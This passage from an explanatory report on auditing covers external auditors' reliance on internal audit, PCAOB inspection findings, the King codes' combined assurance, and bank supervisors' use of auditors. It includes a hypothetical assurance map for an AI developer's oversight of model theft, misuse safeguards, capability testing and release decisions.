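Rechecking the sheet won't show what the internal auditor noticed and left out. An outside auditor might see that some boxes are empty, or that the ovens at the back are covered in years of dust, and ask why. An internal auditor who doesn't want to embarrass the company can record the right number of pallets and keep quiet. The IAASB suggests that the firm remind internal auditors to report any accounting issues they come across, but this only works if they are willing to do so. The confidentiality agreement has a similar weakness,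 because it requires employees to keep secrets from their employer. Supervision therefore replaces some of what independence provides, mainly when the firm can check the results afterwards.

It does less to address the FRC's other concern, how the audit looks to investors. The IAASB accepts that excessive direct assistance may affect how people see the auditor's independence, but the FRC's announcements do not measure how much investors minded. Accountancy Age's *FRC draws line between internal and external audit staff* (2013) quoted a critic of the ban who said that direct assistance had not worried companies' stakeholders. CIPFA questioned banning direct assistance in all audits because it doubted that people who use the accounts of charities, smaller companies and public bodies had the same concerns as investors in large listed companies.

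CIPFA also reported that the FRC had gone against almost all the respondents to its 2012 consultation. Most of the 25 respondents in 2025 supported the ban for sustainability reports, but only 2 of the 25 were investors. This is weak evidence that opinion has shifted, since they were commenting on a different kind of work and many liked that the ban matched the existing rule.

A ban may also discourage cooperation that it doesn't forbid. The Chartered IIA's *Response to the Proposed International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) (UK) 5000* (2025) accepted the principle of protecting independence but warned that outside assessors might stop sharing information with internal auditors and repeat their work. Accountancy Age misread the rule in 2013, reporting that the FRC had stopped external auditors from seeking "help or guidance" from internal audit, when they could still ask questions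 and use finished work. The Chartered IIA also cites Sir Donald Brydon's 2019 review of auditing, which found that British auditors made very limited use of internal audit. Brydon blamed the complexity of the standard, so his finding doesn't show that the ban was responsible. The FRC answered these concerns in 2025 by adding a reference to the rules on using finished work.

Direct assistance is easiest to justify when the external audit firm chooses the items, the instructions leave little room for judgement and a reviewer can check the evidence later. An internal auditor can reasonably match invoices to orders and delivery notes, check the ages of unpaid bills, recalculate totals or trace payments through the accounting system. Stock counting is harder to delegate because pallets move, so the supervisor has to recheck them promptly, and because a good counter notices things the count sheet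 doesn't cover. The firm should still do the valuations, surprise tests and confirmation requests itself.

Direct assistance may save little, because the audit firm's junior staff can do most of the suitable tests cheaply. CIPFA thought many auditors would avoid direct assistance unless it saved substantially more than the cost of the extra review, and knew of relatively few public sector audits that used it. Where a country bans the practice, internal auditors can still run many of the same tests for their own audit plan, and the external auditor can assess the results as finished work.

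## What studies and inspections show about reliance and audit quality

Accounting firms have a lot of discretion over how much to rely on a client's internal auditors, so they can rely too little or too much. PCAOB inspectors, who review the working papers of completed audits, have found US firms doing both. Academic researchers have mostly studied whether reliance makes an audit cheaper or faster, which is easier to measure than whether it makes the audit better.

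### Too little reliance in the first audits of internal control

The larger US listed companies had their first audits of internal control under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2004 and 2005, and many complained about the cost. Financial Executives International surveyed 217 companies with average revenues of $5 billion and found that they had spent an average of $4.36 million and nearly 27,000 hours on the first year of compliance. At a public round table in April 2005, some critics partly blamed the cost on auditors not using enough of other people's work.

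In its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005), which cites this survey, the PCAOB agreed that the costs had been too high, although it had not analysed them in detail. It argued that auditors who redo other people's tests of low-risk controls may add to the cost without improving the audit, and may spend too much of their time on controls that matter little. For example, if the wholesaler's audit firm spends a week repeating sound tests of invoice approvals, it has one less week to find out who can alter the ledger by hand.

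Inspectors then looked at a limited selection of these first audits and found that some auditors had used less of other people's work than the rules allowed. The PCAOB's *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) suggests several reasons. Some audit teams chose to do everything themselves in the first year because they thought this would produce the best audit and save time later. Others worried about deadlines, since many companies finished their own tests only around the end of the year and waiting for those results might have made the auditors' reports late.

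Some auditors had also misunderstood the standard's requirement that they obtain the "principal evidence" for their opinion, thinking they had to do most of the work by some numerical measure. The PCAOB replied that the requirement was mainly about quality, and that an auditor's own work on high-risk controls should carry more weight. Most firms' methods in 2004 also sorted controls into three categories, including one where auditors should not rely on other people's work at all. The PCAOB had proposed similar categories in a draft of the standard but left them out of the final version.

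The PCAOB did not say how many audits had this problem. But auditors had acknowledged before the inspections that they needed to use more of other people's work, so there is little reason to doubt that under-use was real. It is much harder to say how much under-use cost, because many companies were documenting their controls for the first time, and most of the inspected audit teams had audited the controls and the accounts separately, which also duplicated work.

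### Too much reliance on high-risk controls

In 2007 the PCAOB replaced the standard with Auditing Standard No. 5, now numbered AS 2201, partly to eliminate unnecessary work. PCAOB inspectors reviewed more than 250 audits that the eight largest US firms carried out in 2007 and 2008. The PCAOB's *Report on the First-Year Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 5* (2009) found that most of the auditors' decisions about using other people's work were consistent with their assessments of those people's competence and objectivity. It also found that some auditors could have used more of other people's work on low-risk items, such as certain reports that a company's computer system produces.

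Other auditors had relied on such work more than the risk justified. The PCAOB gives the example of controls over journal entries, which are changes made directly in the accounting records. A finance director could use a journal entry to move £2 million of this year's costs into next year, bypassing the controls on ordinary payments, so an outside auditor has good reason to test these controls itself instead of relying on tests by the finance director's colleagues.

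In some audits, the firm did little or nothing to find out whether the people whose work it used were competent, or did not properly assess their objectivity. This happened particularly with company staff outside internal audit. American auditors may use these employees' work as evidence about financial controls, but only if they assess the employees' competence and objectivity.

Inspectors also found many cases where the amount of retesting seemed unrelated to the risk. Some auditors retested 20% of the controls that others had tested, whatever the controls were for. This is a poor use of time. Suppose the wholesaler's internal auditors tested 100 invoice approvals and 100 journal entries, and recorded five wrong results in each group. If the audit firm retests 20 randomly chosen items from each group, it has about a 68% chance in each of finding at least one wrong result. If it retests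 5 invoices and 35 journal entries instead, the chance falls to about 23% for the invoices but rises to about 89% for the journal entries. The firm still retests 40 items, but it is more likely to find a wrong result among the journal entries, where one could hide a fraud.

An auditor can also misuse sound work. In some audits, the firm did not consider whether weaknesses that other people had found were serious when combined with weaknesses found elsewhere. Suppose the wholesaler's internal auditors discover that two former employees can still log in to the payment system, and the audit firm discovers that nobody reviews payments below £5,000. The company might tolerate either weakness alone for a month, but together they allow a former employee to steal £4,900 at a time.

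In the 2008 inspections, problems with using other people's work were less common than errors in assessing risks, evaluating company-wide controls and deciding how to test individual controls. By the 2010 inspections, however, the PCAOB listed such problems among the six most pervasive kinds of deficiency in audits of internal control.

The PCAOB's *Observations from 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) covers 309 audits. In 46 of them, or 15%, the audit firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls, and in 39 of those 46 it also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. The two failures tend to go together because an auditor who trusts the controls tests the accounts less. In the 2011 inspections, the share of audits with too little evidence about controls rose to about 22%.

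When firms misused other people's work, it was most often the work of internal auditors. Some firms used it in high-risk areas that required significant judgement, including parts of revenue and the valuation of complex securities. One audit team used internal audit's tests of the controls over revenue without repeating any of them. The file did not record the type, timing or number of these tests, so a reviewer could not have told from it whether the work was good enough to use.

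The 15% and 22% figures cover every kind of failing, and the PCAOB did not publish a separate one for misplaced reliance. Its inspectors also reviewed only parts of the audits they selected, so these percentages aren't estimates of how often all audits fail. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, because the wholesaler may have recorded its revenue correctly even if the audit firm failed to test it properly.

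The PCAOB's staff addressed the subject again in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) because inspections were still finding similarly high levels of deficiencies. The alert did not change the rules, but it listed complex controls and controls against specific fraud risks among those for which auditors should make little or no use of other people's work.

The inspections can't show whether the PCAOB caused the later problem by pressing for cheaper audits in 2005, because the PCAOB did not measure how much firms relied on other people's work each year. A firm can also rely too little in one area and too much in another. In 2008, some firms repeated too many tests of simple system reports and too few tests of journal entries. A firm that only raised or lowered its overall reliance would make one of these mistakes worse.

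### What sways an auditor's decision to rely

Financial pressure may explain some of the over-use of internal auditors' work. Gramling (1999) found that when audit managers planned their work, pressure from clients over fees affected their decisions about relying on internal auditors. The partners' stated preferences did not offset this effect. Gramling also suggested that competition between accounting firms could lead managers to rely more on internal auditors to cut hours, even if no client asks for a lower fee.

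Fee pressure is a bad reason to rely on internal auditors, because they do not become more competent or objective when the wholesaler demands a 10% discount. The PCAOB named reductions in audit staff and the resulting workload, but not fees, as possible causes of the deficiencies it found in its 2010 inspections. An overworked audit team is tempted to accept tests already in the file, much as a team under fee pressure is.

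External auditors do respond to some threats to internal auditors' objectivity. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground, where promising employees work before moving into management. Messier and colleagues found that external auditors consider internal auditors in such companies less objective and rely on them less, according to *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground* (2018), an experiment with 79 internal auditors that builds on their work. This fits the concern in AS 2605 about internal auditors who examine departments they are about to join.

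Researchers have not settled how external auditors reach an overall judgement about an internal audit function. *External Auditors' Evaluation of the Internal Audit Function* describes earlier research on this question as mixed and inconclusive. The paper reports an experiment in which external auditors received evidence about internal auditors' competence and the quality of their work.

### Whether reliance lowers the cost

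Most studies of cost look at the outside auditor's fee. *The Contribution of Internal Audit as a Determinant of External Audit Fees* (Felix, Gramling and Maletta, 2001) surveyed the internal and outside auditors of 70 large American companies outside the financial sector and matched their answers with public data. The companies came from 29 industries, and their outside auditors included all six of the largest international accounting firms at the time. Fees were lower where internal audit contributed more to the outside audit.

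A simplified version of the model that researchers use for such comparisons is

log(fee) = a + b × internal audit's contribution + c × size + d × complexity + e × risk + error.

The researchers estimate the coefficients from the companies' data. A negative value of b means that, among companies of similar size, complexity and risk, those whose internal auditors contribute more pay lower fees. The error term stands for everything else that affects the fee.

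Felix and colleagues also found that better internal audit functions contributed more. The internal auditors' availability and their coordination with the outside firm also mattered, but their effect depended on how prone the audited areas were to error before taking account of controls.

In a later study with a similar design, *Internal Audit Attributes and External Audit's Reliance on Internal Audit*, Mohamed, Mat Zain and colleagues (2012) examined 73 listed companies in Malaysia. They found that audit fees were lower where internal audit contributed to the external audit, and also where the internal audit function had existed longer and its staff had more training, experience and certificates. They concluded that internal audit work replaces some of the outside auditor's work.

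Other researchers have not consistently found this saving. *Reconciling Archival and Experimental Research* (Prawitt, Sharp and Wood, 2011) reports that surveys and experiments suggest internal audit can reduce the external auditor's fee, but studies of existing company data generally find either no relation or higher fees where internal audit appears to contribute more. *The Relationship Between Internal Auditing and External Audit Fees* (2017), a study of companies in Kuwait, also describes the earlier results as mixed.

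One likely reason for the disagreement is selection. Companies with strong internal audit differ from other companies in ways that also affect the fee. Suppose the wholesaler and a competitor have the same revenue and number of warehouses. The wholesaler's board is worried about fraud at its overseas branches, so it hires better internal auditors and also asks the accounting firm for £80,000 of extra testing. The firm saves £50,000 by relying on the internal auditors. The wholesaler still pays £30,000 more than its competitor, and a researcher who doesn't know about the board's worries might conclude that internal audit raises fees.

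Selection bias can also exaggerate the saving. A company with tidy records is cheaper to audit and may also be more likely to have a good internal audit function. Its audit fee would then be low even if the accounting firm never read an internal audit report.

*The effect of internal audit function quality and internal audit contribution* (Mat Zain, Zaman and Mohamed, 2015) used a matched survey of internal and external auditors to separate the quality of internal audit from the external auditor's reliance on it. Companies with better internal audit paid higher external audit fees, but reliance on internal audit was associated with lower fees. These results are consistent with cautious companies buying more checking of every kind and then recovering part of the cost through reliance, but other explanations are possible because the accounting firms were not randomly assigned to rely on internal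 audit.

Findings may also depend on how researchers measure internal audit's contribution. Company records rarely show how much of an internal auditor's work the outside firm used, so researchers may have to use a proxy such as the internal audit budget, which could also pay for work unrelated to the accounts. Surveys ask about reliance more directly, but a chief audit executive may overestimate how useful the department was, and an accounting firm may be reluctant to admit how little it tested. Surveying both sides, as Felix, Gramling and Maletta did, makes exaggeration by either side easier to notice.

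Reliance may also save fewer hours than the fee studies suggest. Felix, Kizirian and Sneathen (2005), in *The Effect of an Internal Audit Function on Audit Effort*, found that the degree of reliance affected when external auditors did their work, but not what kind of work they did or how much. Auditors who relied heavily on internal audit moved work from the end of the year to earlier months. An accounting firm might still charge less for the same number of hours, because its staff are usually busiest after the year's end.

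The outside fee is also only part of what the company spends. If the wholesaler's accounting firm charges £20,000 less because the internal auditors did an extra £25,000 of testing and paperwork for the firm, the wholesaler loses £5,000. If the internal auditors would have done that work anyway, the wholesaler saves the full £20,000. It is reasonable to expect a lower outside fee when an accounting firm relies on good internal audit work, but the evidence does not justify promising a particular saving or lower total spending on checking.

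### Whether reliance makes the audit faster

Pizzini, Lin and Ziegenfuss studied audit delay, the time between the end of a company's financial year and the auditor's report. They used data from 216 organisations and assessed each internal audit function on its competence, its objectivity, the quality and scope of its fieldwork, and how much the organisation invested in it. According to the Journal of Accountancy, better internal audit functions were associated with delays about 3.1 to 3.9 days shorter, which the researchers attributed to the internal auditors' competence and the quality of their fieldwork. When external auditors relied on tests that internal auditors had performed on their own, the delay was 4.1 to 6.6 days shorter.

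A few days can matter to a listed company with a filing deadline. The result is plausible because it fits the finding that reliance moves work to earlier months. If the wholesaler's internal auditors have tested the payment controls by September, the accounting firm can review those tests in October and has less to do in January. In 2004, by contrast, companies finished their own tests so late that some auditors thought it too risky to wait for them.

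Selection is a problem here too, because the same good management may have produced both the internal audit function and the ability to close the books quickly, which usually lets the audit finish sooner. Investors also can't infer much about audit quality from a short delay, since the audit team that used internal audit's revenue tests without repeating any of them presumably saved time as well.

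### Whether reliance makes the audit better

An audit is good if the auditor would find a material error in the accounts and report it. Nobody can observe this directly, because an error that everyone missed looks the same as no error. Researchers therefore often treat a restatement, a company's correction to accounts it has already published, as a sign that the original audit failed.

Restatements are an especially unreliable measure of audit quality in studies of internal audit, because internal auditors help find the errors that lead to restatements. Suppose outside auditors miss material errors in the accounts of 40 companies in each of two groups of 1,000. Internal auditors later find the errors at 20 of those companies in the first group, where internal audit is strong, but at only 10 in the second, where it is weak. The restatement rate is then 2% in the first group and 1% in the second,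 although the outside audits were equally bad. If the outside auditors relied more on internal audit in the first group, reliance would appear to harm audit quality.

The bias can also go the other way. Strong internal auditors may persuade a company to correct its errors before the outside auditors arrive, which leaves fewer errors to miss. The company would then have few restatements even if relying on their work had made the outside audit less thorough.

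Wehrhahn and Velte reviewed 71 quantitative studies, published between 2005 and 2022, on audit committees, external auditors and internal control. But direct tests of whether relying on internal auditors makes the external audit more accurate are hard to find. Some recent work is still about how auditors decide to rely. In *The effect of the internal audit function's perceived assurance versus advisory purpose*, Barr-Pulliam, Eulerich and Ratzinger-Sakel (2024) examined whether external auditors' reliance depends on whether they think internal audit exists mainly to check the company or to advise it. Chui, Pike and Martin (2024) surveyed external auditors about coordinating their work with internal audit. They say academic research has found that this relationship has the potential to improve audit quality and efficiency, which is weaker than finding that it usually does.

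The PCAOB's inspections bear more directly on the question, because inspectors examine the evidence behind an opinion instead of waiting for a restatement. The inspections give good reason to think that reliance damages an audit when the firm uses it for high-risk judgements or doesn't test the work it uses. They can't show how reliance affects audits on average when firms follow the rules, because the PCAOB did not compare the failure rates of audits that relied heavily on internal auditors with those that relied on them very little.

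A fairer test would start with controls for which an accounting firm is willing to rely on the internal auditors. The firm would choose half of these controls at random, also test those in full itself, and count the serious problems that the internal auditors had missed. If there were almost none, the firm would have reason to think that it loses little by relying on the internal auditors for the other half. Accounting firms already collect some of this information because they have to retest part of the internal auditors' work, but a firm that retests only the easiest items will make reliance look safer than it is.

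## Combined assurance in the King codes: dividing coverage among assurance providers

So far, this report has discussed how one accounting firm decides how much to use the work of one internal audit function, but a large company has many other checkers. The kitchen equipment wholesaler might also have a compliance officer, a fire inspector and a consultant who verifies its carbon emissions. If each examined the warehouse without knowing what the others had covered, three of them could test the fire doors while nobody checked the ovens for gas leaks.

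Combined assurance means planning the work of all these checkers together, so that each significant risk gets enough attention without needless repetition. The idea comes from South Africa's King codes, a series of corporate governance codes that began in 1994. They are named after Mervyn King, who chaired the committee that wrote the first four. The codes make the company's board responsible for dividing up the work.

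### From King III to King V

The Institute of Directors in Southern Africa's *King Report on Governance III* (2009), usually called King III, introduced combined assurance and made the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees auditing, responsible for it. The committee had to ensure that managers, internal checkers and outside checkers together covered the company's significant risks. Under the institute's *Code of governance principles* (2009), the committee should have at least three members, all independent directors with no part in running the company. King III took effect on 1 March 2010, according to KPMG's *Corporate Governance and King III* (2016).

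The audit committee needed this evidence because King III also made it report every year on whether the company's internal financial controls were effective. Larger American companies get an opinion on this from their external auditor, but King III did not require one. Internal audit reviewed the controls each year, and the committee considered that review along with what it heard from managers, the external auditor and others. Decaux's doctoral thesis on combined assurance, *Internal Auditing and Organizational Governance*, starts from the same difficulty, which is that boards often have to vouch for their organisation's controls and it is hard to see how they can do so from scattered reports.

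The Institute of Directors in Southern Africa's *King Report On Corporate Governance For South Africa 2016* (2016), or King IV, used broader terms than King III and added supplements for municipalities, charities and others, to make the code easier for every kind of organisation to apply. Under King III, in 2009, combined assurance was meant to inform the audit and risk committee. King IV extended it to also cover the information that managers use for decisions and the reports that the organisation publishes. The board took overall responsibility, chose the design of the model, and delegated oversight to the audit committee, if it had one.

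King IV counts operating managers who own a risk as assurance providers, along with internal auditors, external auditors and government inspectors. Financial audit uses the term more narrowly, and ISA 610 would treat a manager's check as one of the company's controls. A board can learn something from a warehouse manager's weekly stock count, but the manager has an interest in the result. King IV recommends that directors treat any assurance they receive with professional scepticism and form their own opinion.

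King V, the current code, was published on 31 October 2025 and replaces King IV for financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026, according to the summary of the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Report* (2025). The institute's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025) keeps the board accountable for combined assurance and lets it delegate the work to the audit committee. The code separates managers and compliance specialists from "assurance service providers", and the board should make sure the providers' work is free from bias and interference. The recommendations on combined assurance no longer mention information for internal decisions or the need for scepticism.

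The code is voluntary, although Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* notes that companies listed in Johannesburg have to adopt certain parts of it.

### How to draw an assurance map

An assurance map is a table with a row for each risk and a column for each assurance provider. It shows a board who covers what, which the board can't tell from separate audit reports. The IIA's *Coordination and Reliance* (2025), a recommended but not compulsory practice guide for chief audit executives, describes recording how much assurance each provider gives on each area of risk. Building a simple map takes five steps.

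1. List the risks that matter most, each narrow enough for someone to check. "Technology" is too broad, for example, but "a former employee can still log in to the payment system" is specific enough.
2. List everyone who checks any of them, including managers and outsiders.
3. In each cell, write what the provider did, when, and how deeply. Reading a policy is shallower than testing whether staff follow it.
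4. Record how far the board can trust that work, given the provider's competence and objectivity on that particular risk.
5. Read along each row to find risks that nobody has checked well, and risks that several people have checked in the same way. Then change the plans for the next year.

Each provider gets a separate trust rating for each risk. The wholesaler's internal auditors, for example, may be very good at testing invoices but know nothing about gas valves.

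If the chief audit executive draws the assurance map, they will be rating their own department, so the audit committee should fill in the internal audit column itself. The committee has some evidence for that rating, since King V recommends an independent quality review of internal audit at least every five years.

### Four risks at an AI developer

King V recommends that boards consider periodic assurance on the technology their organisation develops or uses, and makes separate recommendations on AI. Below is a hypothetical map for an AI developer. The four risks are that someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), that users get around the safeguards against misuse, that tests miss a dangerous capability, and that executives release a model in breach of the company's own safety rules.

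| Risk | Management | Internal audit | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Security team reviews access daily. Deep, medium trust | Tested 80 staff accounts in March. Deep, high trust | Nothing |
| Misuse safeguards | Safeguards team attacks its own filters weekly. Deep, medium trust | Read the team's reports. Shallow, medium trust | Attacked the filters for two weeks in May. Deep, high trust |
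| Capability testing | Evaluation team ran 400 tasks. Deep, medium trust | Confirmed that all 400 results were on file. Shallow, low trust | Reran 60 of the 400 tasks. Fairly deep, high trust |
| Release decisions | Executives sign their own checklist. Shallow, low trust | Nothing | Nothing |

The largest gap is in release decisions, because the executives who make them are also the only ones who check them. Internal audit could fill much of this gap without knowing how to test a model. It could find out whether the required test results reached the executives before they approved the release, whether anyone objected, and what happened to the objection. But if the chief executive approves releases and also sets the chief audit executive's bonus, the board should trust this work less. The outside assessor could do the same review only if the company let it see the minutes and emails.

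No outsider has looked at model theft. The board may decide that internal audit's work is enough, or pay a certification body to examine the company's security. An outside assessor wanting to rely on internal audit could reasonably start with this work, because testing whether 80 accounts have the right permissions takes little judgement and is easy to repeat. But the assessor shouldn't simply copy the "high trust" rating from the map, which the board made for its own use. An outsider still has to make its own assessment of the internal auditors, as an accounting firm does.

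The safeguards team and the assessor have done similar work on misuse safeguards. Cutting one of them to save money would probably be a mistake here, since the assessor may try attacks that the people who built the filters didn't think of. King III recommends that the overlap between internal and external audit "optimises" the assurance the company gets from both, which allows deliberate repetition on serious risks.

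Internal audit earns little trust on capability testing because its staff can't tell whether the tasks are any good. The quickest remedy would be to recruit someone from the evaluation team. Under the IIA's *Combined PAs* (2009), a collection of older guidance, auditors who move from another department should wait at least a year before auditing the work they used to do. The recruit could review the security team's work in the meantime. The same guidance lets internal audit bring in outside specialists, so the company could also hire someone who has never worked on its evaluations.

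### When internal auditors rely on outsiders

Internal auditors can also rely on other assurance providers. Standard 9.5 of the Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, requires a chief audit executive to coordinate with assurance providers inside and outside the organisation and to consider relying on their work. The earlier rule, Standard 2050, said only that the chief audit executive "should" do these things.

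The IIA's *Implementation Guide 2050*, written for the earlier rule, lists competence, objectivity and care as the things to weigh before relying on someone else's work. The chief audit executive should also understand the scope, objectives and results of the work, and use a consistent process for deciding when to rely on it. An accounting firm has to answer similar questions about internal audit.

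At the AI developer, the internal auditors might use the outside assessor's two weeks of attacks on the filters, because they couldn't do that work as well themselves, but they would need to read more than the conclusion of the assessor's report. If the assessor wrote all its attacks in English, and the company replaced one of the filters in July, the report from May gives much less assurance than the map suggests. Internal audit remains responsible for what it tells the board about the safeguards.

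Mutual reliance can become circular. Suppose that in June internal audit tells the board that the safeguards work, relying on the assessor's report. In September the assessor returns to examine the next model, reads internal audit's conclusion, and cuts its own testing from two weeks to three days. Two organisations now appear to support the claim that the safeguards are sound, but most of the evidence is still the assessor's May test of an older model. To prevent this, the map should record who did the tests behind each conclusion and on which version of the model.

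### What happens in practice

Many South African organisations say in their public reports that they have a combined assurance framework, but adoption has been uneven, and some have not done the mapping and integration that would make the framework useful. Using the term is much easier than getting a security team, an accounting firm and an environmental consultant to agree on how deeply each has tested something.

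Lewis (2014) studied internal audit's role in combined assurance under King III. Chief audit executives in the financial services industry regarded internal audit as one of the most important participants. They are well placed to know, but they were judging the importance of their own departments. Their view can't show whether combined assurance found more problems or gave anyone outside the company more confidence.

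A company's claim to use combined assurance gives investors good reason for more confidence only if they can see what assurance was done. King IV recommends that published reports describe the nature, scope and extent of the assurance behind them, and that the board explain the basis for its statement that the report is sound. Investors learn very little from reading that a company "applies a combined assurance model", because three managers signing each other's checklists could fit that description. They learn more from reading that an outside firm recounted the stock.

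### Whether coordinated checkers share blind spots

Coordination may make the checkers too similar. All three providers worked from the same 400 tasks on capability testing, even though that row of the developer's map has an entry in every column and looks much better covered than release decisions. If none of those tasks would reveal that the model can help someone attack a power grid, for example, all three providers could do their work perfectly and still miss it.

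The effect can be large. Suppose each of three checkers has a 70% chance of noticing a particular dangerous capability. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three miss it is

0.3³ = 0.027, or about 3%.

Now suppose that they all use one set of tasks, and there is a 20% chance that the set doesn't test for this capability at all. When it does, each checker has an 87.5% chance of noticing. Each is then exactly as good as before, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. But the probability that all three miss the capability is

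0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202, or about 20%.

One checker alone would miss it 30% of the time. Adding a second reduces the miss rate to about 21%, and the third makes almost no difference. More checkers could not bring the rate below 20% while they all use the same tasks. A board that counted the filled cells in the row would greatly overestimate its protection.

Combined assurance can make this worse. The IIA's guide describes how a chief audit executive can align the different providers' risk assessments, which makes it easier to compare their work and find gaps. But if all the providers adopt the same list of risks, a risk missing from that list will be missing from every provider's plan. The assurance map won't show the gap either, because it has no row for that risk.

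Leaving the providers uncoordinated wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer might still give them all the same tasks and documents. A map that records where each provider got its evidence would at least reveal that their agreement rested on one source, which nobody would notice otherwise. The objection is therefore stronger against coordination that standardises what providers look for than against coordination that only divides the work and compares the results.

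The board could have the outside assessor write its own list of risks before it sees the company's, then compare the two. If the assessor has 30 days, it might spend 10 rerunning the company's tasks to check whether the evaluation team recorded its results honestly, and 20 on tasks of its own to look for what the team left out. Internal audit can also examine how the evaluation team chose its 400 tasks and which proposed tasks it dropped.

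Lists written separately may still not be independent. An assessor whose staff came from the developer's evaluation team may write much the same list without seeing the original, so the board also needs to know where the assessor's staff learned the job.

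## Bank supervisors' use of banks' internal and external auditors

A company's board usually decides who checks the company, but the law gives government supervisors the right to examine banks. In the United States, the Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks and some of the banks themselves. It assigns each large institution a dedicated team, which meets managers and reads internal reports throughout the year.

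Even a dedicated team of examiners can test only a small part of a large bank, so examiners use the work of the bank's auditors, as an accounting firm would. If the internal auditors do poor work, an accounting firm can only use less of it, but a supervisor can order the bank to improve its internal audit.

### How Federal Reserve examiners decide to rely

The Federal Reserve's procedure comes from two policy letters. The older one, SR 03-5, is the *Interagency Policy Statement on the Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing*, which four federal agencies issued in 1997 and revised in 2003. Under it, examiners should have full and timely access to a bank's internal auditors and to their working papers, risk assessments, plans, reports and budgets. If the bank is slow to provide this access, the examiners may have to widen their examination and the bank may face further action, so it has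 little to gain from withholding an embarrassing report.

The later letter, SR 13-1 (2013), is the Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Supplemental Policy Statement* and covers institutions with more than $10 billion in assets. Under it, examiners begin by classifying the whole internal audit function as effective or ineffective. They look at whether the bank follows the practices in the two letters. For example, the board's audit committee should approve the chief audit executive's appointment, appraisal and pay. Auditors who come from another department should wait a year before auditing their old work, and the function should audit high-risk areas at least every 12 to 18 months.

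If examiners judge a bank's internal audit function ineffective, they don't rely on it at all. An effective function may still have defects, such as thin documentation in some audits, as long as the defects don't affect a critical part of its work.

Examiners then decide whether to use a particular audit. It has to be recent and cover the area they are examining. If it is good enough, they may reduce or skip their own testing. In high-risk areas, they consider doing extra work even when the internal auditors are effective and their work is reliable.

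Suppose the bank that lends to the kitchen equipment wholesaler has an effective internal audit function, which tested 120 business loans in March. Examiners who had planned to test 60 loans in May might read internal audit's working papers and test only 20. They might also want to know what would happen to the bank if interest rates rose by three percentage points. A mistake in its forecast could cause the bank to fail, so they have good reason to check the forecast themselves, even if internal audit reviewed it in April.

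SR 13-1 leaves the amount of checking to the examiners and, unlike ISA 610, doesn't require any reperformance. At least once a year, the examiners review the audit committee's independence, the internal auditors' competence, and the quality of the auditors' methods and working papers.

When examiners find internal audit inadequate, SR 03-5 tells them to consider changing the scope of their own examination and to raise the problem with the head of internal audit. If that doesn't settle the matter, they go to senior managers and the board. The agency can take enforcement action over serious weaknesses, and the bank's supervisory rating should reflect what the examiners found.

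### International guidance on internal and external auditors

The Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from many countries, gives similar advice. Its *Internal audit function in banks* (2012) drew on lessons from the financial crisis, and the committee restated the guidance in January 2026 in *Internal audit and control frameworks*. Under the 2026 version, supervisors should meet internal auditors periodically to discuss risks, findings and the audit plan, and decide each time whether senior managers should attend. Supervisors may also ask for internal audit reports "from time to time", which is weaker than the full access that American examiners expect.

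The bank should promptly tell its supervisor when the head of internal audit leaves and why. The supervisor should then consider meeting that person. This is a useful safeguard because someone who resigned over a suppressed report may speak more freely than someone who still works at the bank.

The Basel Committee also warns boards against concluding that internal audit works well just because the supervisor has found no weaknesses. Otherwise the board and the supervisor could end up relying on each other, a kind of circular reliance that can also arise in combined assurance.

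Banks' external auditors can also help the supervisor. The Basel Committee's *External audits of banks* (2014) encouraged regular dialogue between external auditors and supervisors. The restated guidance, *External audit* (2026), describes a duty to alert the supervisor to matters of material significance, which are those that would normally need investigation. The duty applies where the law, a regulation or a formal agreement imposes it. In those countries, an external auditor who reports in good faith does not breach the duty of confidentiality to the bank.

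Suppose a bank's external auditor discovers that the bank has hidden large losses on property loans. Without a duty to alert the supervisor, the auditor might spend months arguing with the bank about the accounts before the supervisor learned of the losses. The Basel guidance on internal audit contains no similar duty for internal auditors. Under that guidance, supervisors should learn of internal auditors' findings by meeting them and asking for their reports.

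In some countries, supervisors can ask a bank's external auditor for work beyond the ordinary audit. British regulators can also require a report from someone other than the auditor. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 calls this a "skilled person", often an accounting firm, law firm or consultancy. The regulator decides what the report must cover. It either approves the bank's choice of firm or appoints one itself, and the bank pays in both cases.

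A skilled person's report is most useful when the supervisor doubts the bank's own auditors or lacks the expertise to investigate. For example, if internal audit has found a bank's anti-money-laundering controls adequate but customers' complaints suggest otherwise, the supervisor can have a specialist firm test the controls. The skilled person is more independent of the bank than its employees are, but a firm that hopes to sell other services to banks may still be reluctant to offend one.

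### Why supervisors can use the work of a bank's employees

Internal auditors at a bank, like those at the wholesaler, depend on their employer for their pay. A supervisor can still rely on them with less risk than most outsiders can, because it has unrestricted access to the bank, can compel it to fix problems and examines it repeatedly. An internal auditor who softens a finding knows that an examiner may read the original working papers months later. One who reports a serious problem to an indifferent board has some hope that the supervisor will make the board act.

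Invited assessors may have none of these powers, although AI companies have compared the evaluators they let in with bank examiners.

Internal auditors may write their reports more cautiously if they know that a supervisor has full access to them, and regulators in some other industries refrain from reading such reports for this reason. Bank supervisors reduce this problem by also reading the working papers and interviewing the auditors, but they would still miss a finding that was never written down.

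### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, although its supervisors had all the powers described above. It had invested heavily in securities that lost value when interest rates rose, and many of its depositors were similar technology companies likely to withdraw their money at the same time.

The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April. Every year from 2017 to 2021, examiners rated risk management at SVB's parent company satisfactory. This rating covered internal controls, including internal audit. The parent passed $100 billion in assets in early 2021 and moved to a team that supervises larger banks, and the new team soon found problems.

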